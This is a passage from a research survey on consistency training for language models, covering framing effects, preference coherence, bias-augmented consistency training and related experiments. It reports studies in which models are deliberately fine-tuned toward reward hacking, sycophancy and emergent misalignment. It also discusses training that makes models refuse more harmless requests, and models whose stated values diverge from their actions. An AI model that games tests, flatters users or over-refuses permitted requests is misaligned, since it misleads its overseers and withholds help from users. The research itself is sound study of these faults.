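Correcting for negation nearly eliminated violations of the negation check but doubled violations of the conditional check. Of the nine checks the correction did not target, four improved and five got worse, and the forecasts became less accurate. One possible reason is that the correction pulls forecasts toward 50 percent. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50 percent passes the checks for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence, but fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Such a forecaster is like a model that satisfies a paired loss by always giving the same answer.

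Paleka and colleagues conclude that correcting one check does not reliably improve the others. This fits the three runs taken together, but the run on expected evidence had better results. Its average violation fell on all ten checks, although the share of negation questions over the threshold rose from 43 to 53 percent. This correction uses forecasts on several related questions, so it may help by averaging out errors or by adding information. They suggest a comparison that could help settle this, in which the model simply considers the related questions before it answers.

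Cost limited the experiments. One round of correction for all ten checks would take 49 calls to a model per question. Four nested rounds would take $49^4$ calls and cost an estimated 2,500 dollars per question, even with a cheap model. Training could avoid this cost at inference, and Paleka and colleagues suggest sampling a few checks at random for each training question. They also warn that a model might learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better, and propose a second model that searches for checks the first will fail.

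The tested forecasters with fewer violations also tended to be more accurate. On questions from prediction markets, the correlation between violations of the conditional check and the Brier score was 0.92. But the negation experiment shows that training a model to be consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. The correlation probably arises partly because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate.

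### Coherence that comes with scale

More capable models also tend to have more transitive preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and looked for cycles among sets of three outcomes. The probability of a cycle fell sharply with model size and capability, dropping below 1 percent in the largest models.

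Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a single utility function could account for each model's choices. They assumed that each outcome's utility is drawn from a normal distribution each time the model chooses, and that the model picks the outcome with the higher utility. Let $d$ be the mean utility of $x$ minus that of $y$, and let $s^2$ be the sum of their two variances. The model then picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\Phi(d/s)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. They fitted the means and variances to some of a model's choices and used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

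Larger models also came closer to expected utility. For a gamble such as a 50 percent chance of 100 dollars, the utility fitted to the gamble was closer to the average of the utilities fitted to its outcomes. This is evidence about the independence condition only if how often a model picks one outcome over another is a good measure of how much more it values that outcome.

These results describe preferences after averaging out order effects. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent. They argue that such answers often do reflect indifference, because models with no preference fall back on one letter. Even so, a low rate of cycles measured this way does not show how strongly the order of the options affects a single answer.

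A gain in coherence after paired training needs a control, mainly because of the trend with scale. If models become more coherent as they become more capable, even without a paired loss, then a drop in cycles after paired training could come from practice with the task or from more decisive answers, which produce fewer cycles by chance. A good control trains the same model on the same questions without the pairing, much as Chua and colleagues' self-training control left out the cues. The noisy-label run in Liu and colleagues' experiment comes close to this, and it produced most of the gain. Comparing a new model with paired training to an older one without it would be much less informative.

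Coherent preferences can also be objectionable. To study how models trade off different goods, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes of the form "$N$ units of $X$", such as a number of lives saved in a given country. For each good they fitted the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

and then calculated how many units of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another. By this method, GPT-4o valued about ten lives in the United States as much as one in Japan. The model may deny any such preference if someone asks about it directly.

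Small differences in the fit can change these exchange rates a lot. If two goods have the same slope $a$, the rate between them is $e^{\Delta b / a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the difference between their intercepts. With a slope of 0.5, a difference of 1.15 gives a rate of ten to one, and half that difference gives about three to one. Mazeika and colleagues discarded goods that the curve fitted poorly, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. The method is still useful for studying paired training, because it can reveal a change in what a model values even when its answers agree across frames both before and after training.

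Mazeika and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger model played people with profiles drawn from US census data. Agreement with the assembly's majority on held-out questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. But preferences that match a majority can still be intransitive. If three citizens rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The risk is greater here because each question went to a different sample of six simulated citizens. The same problem could affect any method that takes its labels from separate votes on each comparison.

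### Stable rankings with unstable strength

A model can also have the opposite problem to the one at the start of this section, with preferences that are transitive but depend on how the options are presented. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found this in twelve models available in June 2026. The models chose between investments, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and answered with a single letter and no reasoning. The tests come from the economics of revealed preference, which studies whether someone's choices could all come from one stable utility function.

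For models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster read the probability of each answer letter directly instead of sampling answers, so sampling noise cannot create a cycle in these models' preferences. To test transitivity, they took three investments where the model preferred A to B and B to C, and checked whether it also preferred A to C. The models passed at or near 100 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random choices. They also reliably ranked one investment above another when it had both a higher return and lower risk.

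They did worst on two tests of invariance. In one, both letters stand for the same investment, so each should get half of the probability. The score is

$$1 - \frac{|P(A) - P(B)|}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

which is 1 for an even split and 0.6 if the model picks A 70 percent of the time. The other test adds a third investment that is clearly worse than the first two, and checks whether the odds between those two stay the same. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Despite the name, it is a different condition from independence in expected utility theory, which concerns mixing gambles.

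Suppose a model picks A over B with odds of four to one, and adding a worse third option reduces the odds to two to one. The model still prefers A, so its ranking is unchanged and still transitive, but when it picks either A or B, it now picks B a third of the time instead of a fifth. Buchanan and Foster describe a general pattern in which the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. This instability changes which option the model prefers only when the model is close to indifferent.

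Near-perfect transitivity is easier to achieve with these investments than with most choices. Each investment comes with two numbers, and any fixed formula that combines them into a score gives a transitive ranking. The 500 outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' study have no such formula, so the low rate of cycles there is more surprising.

Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned one open model toward a chosen attitude to risk. Their utility function is

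$$V = \mu - \beta\,(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and a higher $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. After training, the model's choices closely matched the values of $\beta$ they had set. Since $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$ is the average of the squared return, this is an expected utility function, and a model that followed it exactly would satisfy transitivity and independence as well as invariance to wording. Unlike a paired loss, though, it requires someone to decide in advance how much risk the model should accept, and the formula covers only choices that come with a return and a risk.

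## When a model should not be invariant, or is consistently wrong

The wording of a question can carry information that a sensible listener would use, so a model may be right to answer two versions of a prompt differently. A model that gives both versions the same answer can also be wrong both times. Yet every method so far treats a change of answer as a fault and agreement as the fix.

### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

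"75% lean" and "25% fat" are logically equivalent descriptions of ground beef, since each is true whenever the other is. Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that responding to them differently is irrational only if they are also information equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses.

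Their argument starts from the fact that a listener never receives the bare fact that the beef is 75 percent lean, only the fact that someone said so. Suppose a speaker is more likely to use frame A when some condition $C$ holds than when it doesn't, and otherwise uses frame B. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(C \mid \text{speaker uses A}) > P(C \mid \text{speaker uses B})$$

If $C$ matters to the choice, a rational listener should respond to the frame.

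One candidate for $C$ is that the quantity is higher than usual. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, describe an experiment in which people rolled a die six times and reported the outcome. The die had either one black side and five white ones, or five black sides and one white one. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83 percent of people reported the number of black rolls if black was the rare color, and 36 percent did if it was the common one. A listener who first thinks the two dice equally likely should therefore put the chance that black is the rare color at 70 percent after hearing the number of black rolls, and at 21 percent after hearing the number of white ones. By the same reasoning, a doctor who quotes a treatment's death rate gives some evidence that the rate is unusually high.

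Listeners pick up on this. In another experiment, people poured water from a full cup into an empty one and then put one of the two on a table. They chose the cup that had started full more often when the experimenter asked for "a half-empty cup" than for "a half-full cup".

Leong (2020) reports in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture* that the inferences people draw from a frame are enough to produce a framing effect. One group read a description in one of two frames and guessed what was typical. A second group received these guesses along with a full description that favored neither frame, and its ratings still differed in the usual direction depending on which frame the guesses came from. People who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less to learn from the wording, showed a smaller framing effect for basketball but not for medicine.

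### Whether this excuses reversals in the disease problem

These experiments mostly concern descriptions of a single quantity. Sher and McKenzie say "we do not know" whether the wording leaks important information in choices like the disease problem. In a preliminary experiment, they gave people both numbers for each program, asked which program they preferred, and then had them describe the options to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure program, 81 percent described it by the lives it would save, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble.

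If the committee began with no idea which program the speaker preferred, it would put the chance that the speaker preferred the sure one at 63 percent if the wording was in lives saved and 27 percent if it was in lives lost. This is useful if the committee trusts the speaker's judgment. But most people described the gamble with a mix of lives saved and lives lost, so these figures don't carry over directly to the standard problem, which describes both programs in the same terms.

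A model in a framing test has less reason to follow the wording. The experimenter writes both versions in advance and gives the model both, so the frame doesn't depend on the outbreak and can't be evidence about it. The problem also states the exact consequences of each program, which leaves little to infer about them.

People can keep responding to a frame after it has become uninformative. In Leong's experiments, the framing effect was no smaller when a written scenario stated that a computer had picked the frame at random. But in a repeated game between two players with conflicting interests, speakers no longer chose frames by what was typical, and listeners no longer responded to them systematically. So at least part of the effect looks like a habit that people keep when it is no longer justified. A language model could have learned the same habit from human text, in which case paired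 training would correct a real error.

This defense of paired training is weaker outside tests. When a doctor or a salesperson writes the description, the frame depends on what the writer knows or wants. A model trained on randomly assigned frames may learn to ignore the wording in these cases too.

In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that people can notice an implication and still reject it. They had 597 people read a report that girls and boys perform equally well at math, then say which group is naturally better at it. More people chose boys when the report said that girls do "just as well as boys" than when it said that boys do just as well as girls, since the first wording makes boys the standard. The effect was weaker among people who said those statements had influenced them (51 percent chose boys after the first wording and 29 percent after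 the second) than among the rest (77 and 35 percent). In a second experiment with unstereotyped groups, such as people from Montana and Wyoming, recognizing the influence did not weaken the effect.

Ideally, a model reading such a report could point out what the wording suggests about the writer's assumptions without changing its own estimate of anyone's ability. Rate matching allows such a remark, but training that matches whole responses discourages it.

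### Who decides what is irrelevant

A paired loss works the same way whether or not the difference between two prompts is informative. Whoever pairs the prompts decides that the difference should not matter. Two pairs from Africa and Mani's training data illustrate how that decision can be right or wrong.

In the neutral prompt of one pair, the user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In the cued prompt, the user claims that it is 14, having mistaken the remainder of 56 divided by 21 for the answer, and asks whether that is right. The correct answer is 7 in both cases, so the model should ignore the claim when it calculates but point out the mistake when it replies.

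In the other pair, a user with a small emergency fund asks whether to do anything with it or leave it in a savings account. The cued prompt adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for potentially higher returns. Africa and Mani used this sentence as a cue because they had trained their models to give risky advice after it. Ordinarily, though, a client's attitude to risk is one of the main facts a financial adviser should consider. The best advice about an emergency fund may be the same either way, but a model that learned from such pairs to disregard risk preferences in general would advise people badly.

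A user's suggested answer is harder to classify, because its value depends on how often users are right. Suppose a question has $K$ options, and users name the correct one with probability $r$ and otherwise pick a wrong one at random. Bayes' rule then says that the model should multiply its odds on the suggested option by

$$\frac{r(K-1)}{1-r}$$

With four options and $r = 0.25$, this factor is 1, so the suggestion carries no information. This happens in bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) when the cue points to a random option. With $r = 0.8$, the factor is 12, and a model that gave the suggested option a 10 percent chance should raise it to 57 percent.

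BCT and rate matching make models less responsive to correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, and Gupta and colleagues found the same for activation consistency training (ACT) and attention matching. On questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, responsiveness to cues naming the correct answer fell by between 2 points less and 7 points more, depending on the method, than responsiveness to cues naming another wrong answer.

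They then tried changing BCT's targets to reflect how useful the cue was. One version shifted the model's original answer probabilities toward the suggested option, as if the user were right with probability $r$. Another used the correct labels to keep targets that were already right, correct wrong targets when the cue was right, and drop the remaining questions. Neither version made Gemma or Llama selective about which cues to follow. On Gemma, both versions preserved more of the benefit of correct cues but removed less of the harm from wrong ones.

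This is partly because the task is hard. A bare "I believe the answer is B" contains nothing that distinguishes a correct suggestion from a wrong one, so a model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for deciding whether to accept it. The test would be fairer if some suggestions included a reason or came from a reliable source.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) comes closer to this by separating feedback that contains evidence from feedback that only applies pressure. Several interventions that made models yield less to pressure also made them less likely to correct themselves when given good evidence, even when training aimed to improve both behaviors. The two behaviors rely on overlapping neurons and attention heads, which may be why they are hard to separate, though the overlap varied between models and tasks.

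*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found a similar link without any consistency training. Models that adopted a user's claim more often also updated more on other new information in the prompt, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models. The comparison included models instructed not to be sycophantic, so some models that looked less sycophantic may just have been less responsive to new information in general.

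Training that rewards correct answers may do better, since it gives the model no reason to ignore a correct cue. Gupta and colleagues note that when Wang, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time, the model kept its performance on prompts with correct cues. They also cite work by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal in which preference training taught a model when to accept persuasion and when to resist it. Unlike BCT, both approaches need a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

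### Making a faulty model more consistent

Agreement can also preserve or spread a fault. Training on a majority answer can spread an error to every paraphrase, and BCT against jailbreaks made some models refuse more harmless requests. Africa and Mani tested what happens when the model has a serious fault to begin with. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to misbehave in one of four ways:

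- Reward hacking means gaming the measure of success, for instance by writing code that passes the listed tests without solving the problem.
- Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that develops after training on something narrow, here risky financial advice.
- Spurious correlation means relying on an irrelevant feature. The models learned to rate a restaurant review as positive if it mentioned the ambiance.
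- Sycophancy came from about 20 examples in which a user proposed a correct greatest common divisor and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too.

Africa and Mani repeated the training of the five smaller models with five random seeds, which gave 108 faulty models in total. They then applied seven consistency methods and measured how much each fault changed. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points, for BCT and ACT on the smaller models. A run counts as improved if the fault became less common.

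| Fault | BCT: change | BCT: runs that improved | ACT: change | ACT: runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | 19 of 20 | −55.2 | 20 of 20 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | 19 of 20 | −17.2 | 19 of 20 |
| Spurious correlation | −13.2 | 14 of 20 | +9.5 | 6 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | 7 of 20 | +18.8 | 2 of 20 |

The increase in sycophancy is statistically significant for ACT but not for BCT. If BCT were equally likely to raise or lower sycophancy, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 13 would occur 26 percent of the time. Neither result for spurious correlation is significant.

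The large drops in reward hacking may be misleading. The paper's appendix lists average MMLU scores of 26 percent after BCT and 28 percent after ACT, compared with about 52 percent after the other five methods and 25 percent for guessing. If these figures are right, the training badly damaged the models, and some may have stopped gaming tests because they could no longer do most tasks. The evaluation may instead be faulty, since Mistral-7B averaged 25 percent across all the methods.

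The other five methods train the faulty model on new labels that it produces itself. Africa and Mani compared them with a control that trains the model on its single most likely answer to each prompt, without choosing or revising anything. This table gives average changes in percentage points. The control results cover four of the five smaller models.

| How the labels are made | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy |
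|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer (control) | −7.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Most confident of three sampled answers | −2.8 | 0.0 | +4.2 |
| Best of three differently generated answers, by a ranking model | −27.7 | +0.2 | −1.7 |
| Answers that agree across formats | −2.0 | −1.4 | +4.2 |
| The model's revision of its own draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +7.8 |
| Answer labeled with the model's own score | −1.5 | −1.9 | +6.0 |

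Across all methods and both the smaller and the 70-billion-parameter models, sycophancy decreased in only 43 of 174 runs. Reward hacking decreased in 111 of 175 runs, and emergent misalignment in 115 of 160.

### Why stable faults might grow

Africa and Mani hypothesize that consistency training reinforces behavior that stays the same across prompts and samples, and suppresses behavior that varies. Sycophancy can stay the same because agreeing with the user works in almost any conversation, whereas a reward hack has to fit a particular test. To support this, they compared the labels that an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model produced for the same prompts, and found that the labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The evidence is indirect because it measures agreement between two models, not the stability of one model when its prompt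 changes.

The results for the 70-billion-parameter models fit the hypothesis only with an extra assumption. In these models, the five label-making methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, and reduced emergent misalignment in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the behavior stable. But they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and each of the two large models had only one seed. The hypothesis would be more convincing if someone measured how stable a fault was before training and predicted the direction of the change.

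They also worked out how choosing among sampled answers could amplify a fault. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers are faulty, and the method keeps the highest-scoring of three as the label. If faulty answers always score higher than sound ones, 66 percent of the labels will be faulty. If they always score lower, only 3 percent will be, and if the score is unrelated to the fault, 30 percent will be.

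The score was mostly unrelated to the fault. The share of faulty answers usually varied by less than 10 percentage points between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups. In tests of reward hacking on Llama-3.1-8B, training on one unselected answer worked about as well as, or better than, choosing among up to 16. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is probably a shift in the training distribution. The labels differ from what the model would normally write, and training on them changes its behavior even if nobody selects the better ones.

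Another experiment fits this explanation. Replacing half of the labels with answers from an 8-billion-parameter model without the fault doubled the reduction in reward hacking, but using answers from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model nearly eliminated the reduction. Label quality alone would not explain this difference, so the source of the labels seems to matter.

But a shift in distribution doesn't explain all of these results. The control, which also trains a model on its own answers, left average sycophancy almost unchanged, while four of the five methods that select, revise or score answers increased it. Selecting or revising answers may therefore amplify sycophancy, although only one of the four methods differed significantly from the control. The shift also doesn't fully explain the effect of BCT, which reduced reward hacking by 34 points more than the control did on the same models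 and seeds.

### How far the warning applies

Africa and Mani offer an explanation for their sycophancy result. Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy, but they started from ordinary models, whose answers to neutral prompts are mostly sound. Africa and Mani's models already agreed with wrong answers 78 percent of the time on average. Their answers to neutral prompts often had the same fault, so training on those answers reinforced it.

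This explains why BCT might not reduce sycophancy, but it is a weaker explanation for an increase. If a fault appears in 80 percent of responses to both neutral and cued prompts, training the model to match the two leaves the rate at 80 percent. For the rate to rise, the fault would have to be more common in responses to neutral prompts, and a neutral prompt that asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 contains no claim to agree with. Part of the increase may come from how the losses align the two prompts, which is by counting positions from the end. The prompts in this pair end in different words, so the loss may be comparing predictions that have no reason to match.

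Instruction tuning also seems to protect against the problem. With the five label-making methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 0.2 points on the instruction-tuned version. The warning is therefore less alarming for most people, who use instruction-tuned models. But the comparison leaves out BCT and ACT and covers only one pair of 8-billion-parameter models. Developers who apply consistency training to a base model before instruction tuning would not have this protection.

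Consistency training also affected behavior it did not target. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after training, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. A higher score on this benchmark normally means more compliance, but the paper contradicts itself on whether higher is safer.

Africa and Mani recommend removing faults like sycophancy before consistency training and retesting for harmful behavior afterwards, especially if the model's size has changed. With BCT, developers can also check before training how often a fault appears in the model's answers to neutral prompts.

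## Tests of whether consistency reaches new frames, domains and actions

If a paired test uses the same variations as the training, a model that has memorized an invariance can score as well as one with coherent preferences. Telling them apart requires a test that differs from the training data. The table lists six ways to do this, roughly from least to most demanding, and what each explanation predicts after a model is trained on paired prompts to ignore a cue.

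| What is new in the test | Prediction of memorized invariance | Prediction of general coherence |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | The trained cue loses its effect | The trained cue loses its effect |
| The wording or position of the trained cue | The cue loses its effect only if training varied its wording and position | The cue loses its effect |
| The kind of cue or frame | No more improvement than in a control trained without pairs | Other irrelevant cues and frames lose their effect too |
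| The subject or task | The cue loses its effect only on questions like those in training | The cue loses its effect everywhere |
| The relation among choices | Cycles and other contradictions are as common as in the control | Cycles and other contradictions become rarer |
| The response (an action instead of an answer) | Answers agree, but actions still depend on the frame | Actions agree too, and fit the stated preferences |

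Both accounts predict success on new questions, so such a test cannot distinguish between them. Papers often use "held-out" for both new questions and new kinds of cue. Gupta and colleagues recommend that authors state which they mean.

Failing one of the later tests is strong evidence against general coherence, because a coherent model should pass them all. Passing is harder to interpret, because a model could pass by learning a rule that is broader than memorized invariance but still falls short of coherence. For example, Chua and colleagues' model may have learned to discount any text that points to an answer without giving a reason. A model with that rule would resist many new cues but still reverse its preference when the same outcomes are described as lives lost instead of lives saved.

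### New cues and new subjects

Chua and colleagues' BCT model resisted several new kinds of cue but not a change in option order. Wang and colleagues found a similar limit with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B on questions about mathematics, physics, law and chemistry, then tested it on biology, computer science, economics and health. The only kind of cue in training was a claim that most people choose a certain option. The first three rows of the table give the percentage of questions on which the model kept its original answer when a cue pointed to a wrong one. The last row gives the same percentage when the researchers reordered the options to put the correct one second.

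| Cue | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion (used in training) | 63.6 | 80.0 |
| Appeal to authority | 68.5 | 72.9 |
| Irrelevant distraction | 40.6 | 79.7 |
| Correct option in second place | 38.6 | 36.4 |

The gain on distractions is probably less certain than it looks. The paper lists almost the same untrained scores for distractions on a separate validation set, even though that set has different questions from different subjects, so one set of scores may be a copying error. The results for Llama-3.2-3B don't have this problem. The percentage rose from 42 to 61 for the trained cue, from 33 to 60 for authority and from 40 to 60 for distractions, so the two new cues improved at least as much as the trained one.

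The improvement did not extend to option order. After training, Qwen3-4B was right 90 percent of the time when the correct option came first and 41 percent when it came second, a slightly wider gap than before. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to discount persuasive content in the prompt, not to ignore irrelevant features in general.

Resistance to one cue may transfer to others because the cues influence the answer through the same part of the model. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), Gupta, Zhang and Jin report that a shared set of attention heads carries the influence of several kinds of cue to the answer in multiple-choice questions. These heads exist before instruction tuning. Training that weakens this route would make a model resist all of those cues without changing its preferences. It would probably do little about gain and loss wording, which doesn't single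 out an option for the heads to pick up.

### Political consistency training

A test in a new domain is harder for a model because both the content and the form of the question change. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, after training a model to treat left- and right-wing subjects alike. They were concerned with differences that appear only when responses are compared. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity on request, but it declined to attack Islam as a whole and offered to criticize specific doctrines and movements instead.

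The benchmark has 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. The model gets the same request about both subjects in a pair, for example to argue that the subject is good. These prompts match less closely than gain and loss frames do because they are about different subjects. Some difference in the responses may be justified, for example if one politician's record is worse.

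Phan and colleagues use two measures. Sentiment consistency is how evenly the model treats the two subjects in its tone, emphasis and skepticism. Helpfulness consistency is how fully it does what each prompt asks. Their method has a reward for each, and a model could exploit either one alone:

- With only the sentiment reward, the model can hedge on every subject. Its responses are then balanced but useless.
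- With only the helpfulness reward, the model can argue for whatever position the prompt requests. Each response is then helpful, but the model may still argue more fairly for one side than for the other.

Phan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 with a system prompt, published by its developer Anthropic, that asks for even-handedness. Sentiment consistency rose from 39 to 51 percent, but helpfulness consistency fell from 64 to 52 percent.

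To block both shortcuts, the method mixes the two rewards in one run of reinforcement learning. Half of the roughly 1,000 training prompts ask how good or bad a position or figure is, and earn the helpfulness reward. The other half are open requests of the form "Tell me about X", for which the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{balance}} \times r_{\text{help}}$$

The first factor is 4 for a balanced response, 2 for one that leans slightly to either side and 1 for one that leans strongly. The second is 3 for a helpful response, 1 for an evasive one and 0 for a broken one. A balanced response therefore earns 12 if it is helpful and 4 if it is evasive. A helpful response with a slight lean earns 6, so the model gains more from leaning slightly than from being evasive.

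Neither reward compares the model's responses to two prompts, so the method is not a paired loss in the sense used so far. Another model judges balance by placing a single response on a scale between two prewritten examples on the same topic, called anchors, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. Any consistency comes from holding every response to a common standard. The anchors determine what counts as balanced, so if both lean left, their midpoint does too. Phan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the anchors. They found GPT-5.5 a poor choice because 55 percent of its pairs differed faintly or not at all.

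After training, Qwen3-14B's sentiment consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. The best of the other models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4 and 87.6 percent. These scores depend partly on the judge. With DeepSeek V4 Pro in place of GPT-5.5, the trained model's sentiment consistency was lower, at 45.2 percent, but still more than twice its original score.

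The name "helpfulness consistency" is slightly misleading because the metric is an average over all responses. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50 percent. But at a score of 95.1 percent, the averages for the two sides can differ by at most about ten points.

The gains extended to new wordings. Sentiment consistency rose by 40 points on the one benchmark request form that also appeared in training, "Tell me how good X is", and by 33 to 55 points on the other four. The benchmark's subjects were probably less new, since the training topics came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, which includes many of the same subjects. On a separate set of paired political requests with quite different wording, the share of pairs that the model treated alike rose from 82 to 98 percent.

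### More equal valuations of lives

Phan and colleagues also tested whether the training affected how the model values different people's lives, although no training prompt asked it to trade off lives. They used Mazeika and colleagues' exchange-rate method, in which a rate of 1 means the model values two groups' lives equally. They report the average distance from 1 on a logarithmic scale, and the table shows this distance as a typical ratio.

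| Category | Reference group | Typical ratio before training | Typical ratio after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | White people | 38 | 3.3 |
| Political orientation | Moderates | 28 | 4.8 |
| Public figures | The model itself | 35 | 15 |
| Religion | Atheists | 2.6 | 1.9 |

This transfer from open-ended writing about politics to forced choices about lives is striking, but it shows that the model's preferences changed, not that they are coherent. A model that values one group's lives 38 times as much as another's can be coherent if it does so in every context, however objectionable that is. Preferences are incoherent when, for example, a model values all lives equally if asked about lives saved but unequally if asked about deaths.

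The exchange rates also don't show whether the training made the model less partial to one group or more sensitive to the number of people. In Mazeika and colleagues' formula, $e^{\Delta b/a}$, the rate moves toward 1 if the gap $\Delta b$ between the two groups shrinks or if the slope $a$, which reflects how much the number of people matters, grows.

The model's political preferences also shifted. Its score, based on choices between policy proposals, moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Phan and colleagues place Joe Biden at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at 9.5. They note that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position.

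A test of coherence would instead compare exchange rates across different descriptions of the same options. One version could describe the people saved and another the people who die. If the rates agreed more closely after training, the model would have become more coherent, whether or not the rates were close to 1.

### Preferences that do not act as incentives

All of these valuations come from questions that ask the model to choose A or B. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such choices predict anything about how a model works in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes in four domains: lives saved by religion, lives saved by nationality, animals saved by species, and political policies. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices in each domain. The preferences were coherent by the standards of choice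 tests, since the utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fit, and never less than 88.9 percent.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three other models compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promised outcomes.

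If the preferences worked as incentives, the work done for a preferred outcome should have won more often. Zhou and Ackerman ran three other comparisons to check that work quality could vary and that the judges would notice. The table gives the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, won by work from the first version.

| Versions of the prompt | Wins for the first version | 95 percent interval |
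|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, dispreferred outcome | 51.2 | 48.7 to 53.6 |
| Urging the model to do its best, no such instruction | 76.8 | 71.8 to 81.8 |
| "World-class" writer or translator, "skilled" one | 61.2 | 57.1 to 65.7 |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5 | 35.7 to 45.3 |

Promising a preferred outcome made no reliable difference to the quality of any model's work on any task. Urging the model to do its best improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models had room to improve. The promised outcomes were not simply too weak, because larger differences in utility did not produce larger differences in quality. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change the result.

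This limits what a test of stated choices can show. Paired training could make a model's answers agree under gain and loss wording while its actions still depend on the wording. Conversely, if a reversal appears only when someone asks the model to pick a letter, removing it may not change what the model does in practice.

However, equal effort may still be coherent. A professional translator may care strongly about where the fee goes and still translate equally well for every client. A model might also doubt that the sponsor exists, although the weaker work for harmful outcomes shows that the models responded to the promised consequence in some cases. Preferences may matter more when the action is itself a choice. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects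 on their performance.

Other studies also find a gap between words and actions. *The Personality Illusion* tested 18 models on personality questionnaires and on tasks from psychology. Training had made the models' self-descriptions more stable and consistent with each other, but those descriptions rarely predicted behavior. *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (2025) introduces a benchmark that compares a model's stated opinions with its actions in specific situations, and reports that mismatches are common. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't necessarily help. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o's responses matched its stated values 45 percent of the time without such reasoning and 42 percent with it.

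Even the method of reading a model's answer can affect a test's result. Gupta and colleagues compared the answer letter with the highest first-token probability to the letter in the model's full response, and found that the two differed on as many as a fifth of prompts. A paired test based only on first-token probabilities could therefore show agreement that is absent from the text a user sees.

### Why an invariance can stay where the model learned it

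An early example of an invariance that failed to spread comes from image recognition. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) trained networks to recognize 49 handwritten Japanese characters. The most common character had 4,828 training images and the rarest had 5. In one version of the dataset, every training image was rotated by a random angle. Rotation affects every character the same way, so a network could in principle learn from the common characters that the angle doesn't matter and apply this to the rare ones.

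The network's stability on common characters mostly did not carry over to rare ones. The researchers rotated test images and used the KL divergence to measure how much the network's predictions changed. Predictions were fairly stable for common characters and less stable the rarer the character was. Changing the background brightness or stroke thickness gave the same pattern. Showing the rare characters more often during training reduced the difference but did not remove it.

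A further experiment separated the amount of data from its variety by giving every character the same number of original images but including more transformed versions of the common characters. The pattern remained, so it came largely from how many transformations of each character the network was trained on. The network seems to have learned what particular characters look like at different angles rather than learning that the angle is irrelevant.

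Paired training could fail in the same way if, for example, the gain and loss pairs were all about medicine and the test was about investments. The comparison is only suggestive, because these networks were small and trained from scratch, while a language model has already learned a lot about how wordings relate. Hejabi and colleagues found that training for agreement across templates usually carried over from one language task to another.

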